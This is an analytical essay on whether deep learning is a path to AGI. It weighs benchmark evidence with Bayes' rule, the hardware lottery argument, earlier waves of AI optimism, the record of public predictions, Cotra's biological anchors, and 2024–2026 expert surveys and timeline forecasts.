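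Patel's believer makes a similar point by asking why a stubborn limit should lie exactly between mediocre and advanced reasoning. Critics such as Sutton and LeCun can answer that they have named specific obstacles, lasting learning and the physical world, that current systems have not overcome. Success in mathematics is weak evidence against either critic's position.

A result also counts for more if a critic had ruled it out. Someone who believed in built-in structure could easily have expected learning to master image recognition and fail at reasoning, so the 2012 ImageNet result was nearly as likely on that view as on the opposite one. By contrast, the psychologist Steven Pinker listed things about the rules of language that he said neural networks could not represent, and Patel says that GPT-4 seems, at first glance, to have none of these limitations.

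### Five results or one?

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone gives the view a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then sees five benchmark results, each three times as likely if the view is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, each independent result multiplies the odds by 3, so five independent results raise them to 243 to 4, or 98 per cent. If the five count as only one independent result, the odds rise only to 3 to 4, or 43 per cent.

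| Number of independent results | Each three times likelier | Each 1.5 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| One | 43% | 27% |
| Two | 69% | 36% |
| Five | 98% | 65% |

Results are independent in this sense if, whether the view is true or false, learning one result doesn't change the probability of the next. Benchmark results clearly aren't independent. Suppose a system that has passed one test has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of the others if the view is true, and an 80 per cent chance if it is false. Each further pass then multiplies the odds by only 1.19. The five passes together multiply them by about 6, which raises the probability of the view to 60 per cent.

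The lower of the two original figures is therefore more accurate for most of the 2026 record. GPT-6 Astra's scores in mathematics, programming and games come from one set of weights, one company and largely the same training text. If human writing explains much of the model's success in one subject, it probably does in the others too. The 2015 results were less impressive but in one respect more independent, because separate teams had trained separate networks on photographs, telephone calls and video games. Protein folding and AlphaZero's self-play add some independent evidence, though they share the same learning method and hardware.

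Suppose AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 if the view is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. With the original 20 per cent probability that the view is true, the overall chance is 24 per cent. Counting the results as one piece of evidence raises it to 40 per cent, and counting them as five raises it to 79 per cent.

### Hardware, money and talent

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if its rivals are as good or better. Deep learning is her main example. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were slow at the large matrix multiplications neural networks need. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be good at them. Hooker cites a 2012 project that used 16,000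 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another project did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

An approach that wins this lottery also tends to keep its advantage. Manufacturers now design chips specifically for neural networks, which puts approaches that need different operations at a disadvantage. Researchers have also moved toward deep learning. Joel Klinger and colleagues found in 2020 that the diversity of AI research had stopped growing, and that researchers at companies focused on deep learning more than academics did.

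This objection barely weakens the claim that networks are *a* path to AGI, because it doesn't change what they can do. It does weaken the comparison with other approaches, because deep learning might have beaten a better method that lacked suitable chips. It most weakens the claim that networks are the *only viable* path. A mixed design that received a thousandth of the money could fail for that reason alone, so its failure would be weak evidence against it.

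Defenders reply that rival approaches were also tried at length. From the 1960s to the 1980s, most leading AI researchers wrote rules by hand, and neural networks were out of favour for much of that time. Companies sold computers built to run Lisp, the main language of that tradition. Japan's government spent about $400 million on its Fifth Generation project between 1982 and 1992, partly to build machines for logical inference. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, paid people for decades to enter common-sense facts, but neither it nor the earlier efforts produced a broadly capable system.

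The reply works against hand-written rules but less well against hybrid designs. Computers in the 1980s were far less powerful, and neural networks achieved little on them too. Nobody knows how well a hybrid would perform with as much computation as developers now use for language models.

Money also can't explain the early victories. The network that won ImageNet in 2012 ran on two gaming graphics cards, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million. The largest investments came after these results. Two years after GPT-3, Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that scaling was still a minority approach that didn't interest most deep learning researchers. But in the same essay he credited deep learning's progress almost entirely to hardware and better use of it, which is close to Hooker's view.

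### Earlier waves of optimism

In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The same year, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took nearly forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Each of these forecasts followed some real successes.

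The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this mistake the first-step fallacy. The fallacy is to assume that an early success lies on a continuous path to the goal, so that any improvement brings the goal nearer. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell listed it first of four fallacies in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Her recent examples included self-driving cars, which several companies had promised for 2020.

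This history is a reason to start with a low prior. Promising results and confident researchers had already appeared together twice without leading to AGI, so the combination is weak evidence the third time. But the present results may not be of the same kind. Early programs solved small problems, and the computation they needed grew exponentially with the size of the problem. A planner with ten options at each step has 100,000 five-step plans to consider, but 10^20 twenty-step plans. Deep networks have instead improved as their problems and data grew, and OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with thousands of times less computation.

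Steady improvement does not answer Dreyfus's comparison of AI progress to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon, because the monkey also rises steadily until it reaches the top of the tree. A critic who applies the comparison to deep learning has to identify the limit that corresponds to the treetop. The lack of lasting learning that Sutton complains about is a reasonable candidate. Mitchell's argument that narrow skill need not lead to general intelligence is weaker now than it was in 2021, because it applies fully to a chess program but only partly to a model that does well in many subjects.

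### The record of predictions

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had resolved five and marked only one correct, the prediction that an AI system would win gold at the mathematical olympiad. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be among the boldest. The table lists the four incorrect predictions alongside some errors in the other direction.

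| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Missed |
| Elon Musk | AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei | AI will write 90 per cent of code in 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman | AI agents will join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
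| AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | AI will solve a major unsolved mathematics problem around 2054 | OpenAI claimed such a solution in September 2026 |
| Gary Marcus | Eric Schmidt's 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026 |

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40 per cent at the end of 2025, and it reached 94 per cent by September 2026. But he and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have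 large effects on employment or economic output.

Enthusiasts have mostly been wrong about jobs and daily use, and sceptics about performance on tests. Branwen's 2022 predictions fit this pattern. He correctly suggested that mathematics might be close to a sudden advance. He also predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and later called that prediction his most important error.

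Errors about speed are also weaker evidence than errors about what learning can do. Todd says that in early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he assumed something between the old trend and the new one. Someone could make that mistake while accepting that deep learning leads to AGI. Pinker's list concerned what networks could represent at all, so its failure is stronger evidence.

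Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made a more testable forecast than most in *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems automate AI research and become superhuman during 2027. They described 2027 as the most likely single year but said their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. Even so, the story was closer than most forecasts that expected little to happen.

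### Forecasting from the brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra used a form of the view as an assumption in her forecast: that training methods like those of 2020 could produce transformative AI, given enough computation.

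Ajeya Cotra began her forecast by estimating that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, though the true figure could be many times higher or lower. She then used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and gave each anchor a weight.

| Anchor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Everything one brain computes between birth and adulthood | 5% |
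| A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| The same network with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| The same network with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| A network with about as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Everything that animal brains have computed during evolution | 10% |
| More than any of these | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain performing about 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^24 in that time. GPT-3's training took 3.1 × 10^23 operations, nearly a third as many. Since GPT-3 was nowhere near transformative, Cotra raised the estimate to allow for how inefficiently networks learn, and still gave this anchor little weight. The evolution anchor comes to about 10^41 operations. The two anchors differ by 17 powers of ten, so the forecast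 depends heavily on how much weight each one gets.

The feedback delay matters because it increases the amount of thinking each training example takes. If a model gets feedback after ten seconds, each example takes ten seconds of thinking. If it has to work for a day first, each example takes 8,640 times as much.

Finally, Cotra projected how fast computation would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow, to estimate when somebody could afford the training. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and that training with quick feedback might produce it. In a discussion in late 2023 she put her median for AI that could do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs at about 2036.

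Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2021 that the computation needed for AGI depends on the method, and that the first AGI would probably use a method nobody had in 2020. If so, the brain's computation is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Defenders of the report can answer that a better method would only bring the date forward, so the estimate is still a rough upper limit on the date. But this assumes that the old methods would eventually have succeeded, which is premise 5. The forecast therefore shows what follows from the view but can't count as evidence for it.

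### What researchers and forecasters expect

According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 researchers surveyed 475 others for a project by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, that ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025. In the survey, 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that two thirds of the respondents were academics and 19 per cent worked in companies.

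The question's wording makes the responses strong testimony against the strong scaling hypothesis but weaker against Cannell's view. A respondent who expected AGI to need one new learning rule could answer "very unlikely" and still believe in simple architectures and universal learning. The survey also predates the results of 2026. AAAI (2025) reports that 75 per cent of respondents thought a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding research back, so they might have given high scores less weight than forecasters did.

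Another survey shows how much the wording can matter. The research group AI Impacts polled authors from six leading AI venues in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the researchers put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the researchers' beliefs about AI can hardly explain a gap of 56 years. The gap fits Branwen's complaint in 2020 that AI researchers' forecasts had no coherent model behind them. Only 10 per cent of those invited replied, and the organisers think the leading companies were underrepresented.

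Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a standing panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecast whether more than half its members would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance and, assuming it happens, a 50 per cent chance that it happens by 2050 and a 25 per cent chance by 2039. These figures imply overall chances of roughly 40 per cent by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039.

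The same panel underestimated near-term progress. Its experts expected METR's 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model at 3.1 hours. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, though not by any definite amount, because the panel may have misjudged the remaining obstacles less badly than it misjudged software tests.

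#### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months. Like Cotra, it uses a model in which more computation and better algorithms eventually reach each milestone, so it assumes much of premise 5. One milestone is an automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because of faster growth in METR's time horizons.

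In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two more methods in August, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. But this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the methods share one underlying model and the same people chose the inputs. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. It also says its dates assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

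Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a superhuman AI researcher, one that would let a company replace all its human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
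|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Median 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | Median 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

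METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the November revision. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4 per cent. A result this surprising may mean the model was wrong, but it also makes a measurement error more likely. At the bottom of METR's range, AI's own contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2, and the case for such early dates would be much weaker.

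Naam calculates that AI agents doing real work reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on benchmark scores imply tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. These figures don't rule out a large speed-up in research, because people can check the agents' work and redo what fails, but a superhuman AI researcher would have to succeed without that help.

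In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the November revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He warns that when progress is exponential, small differences in how fast it accelerates can shift the date a lot.
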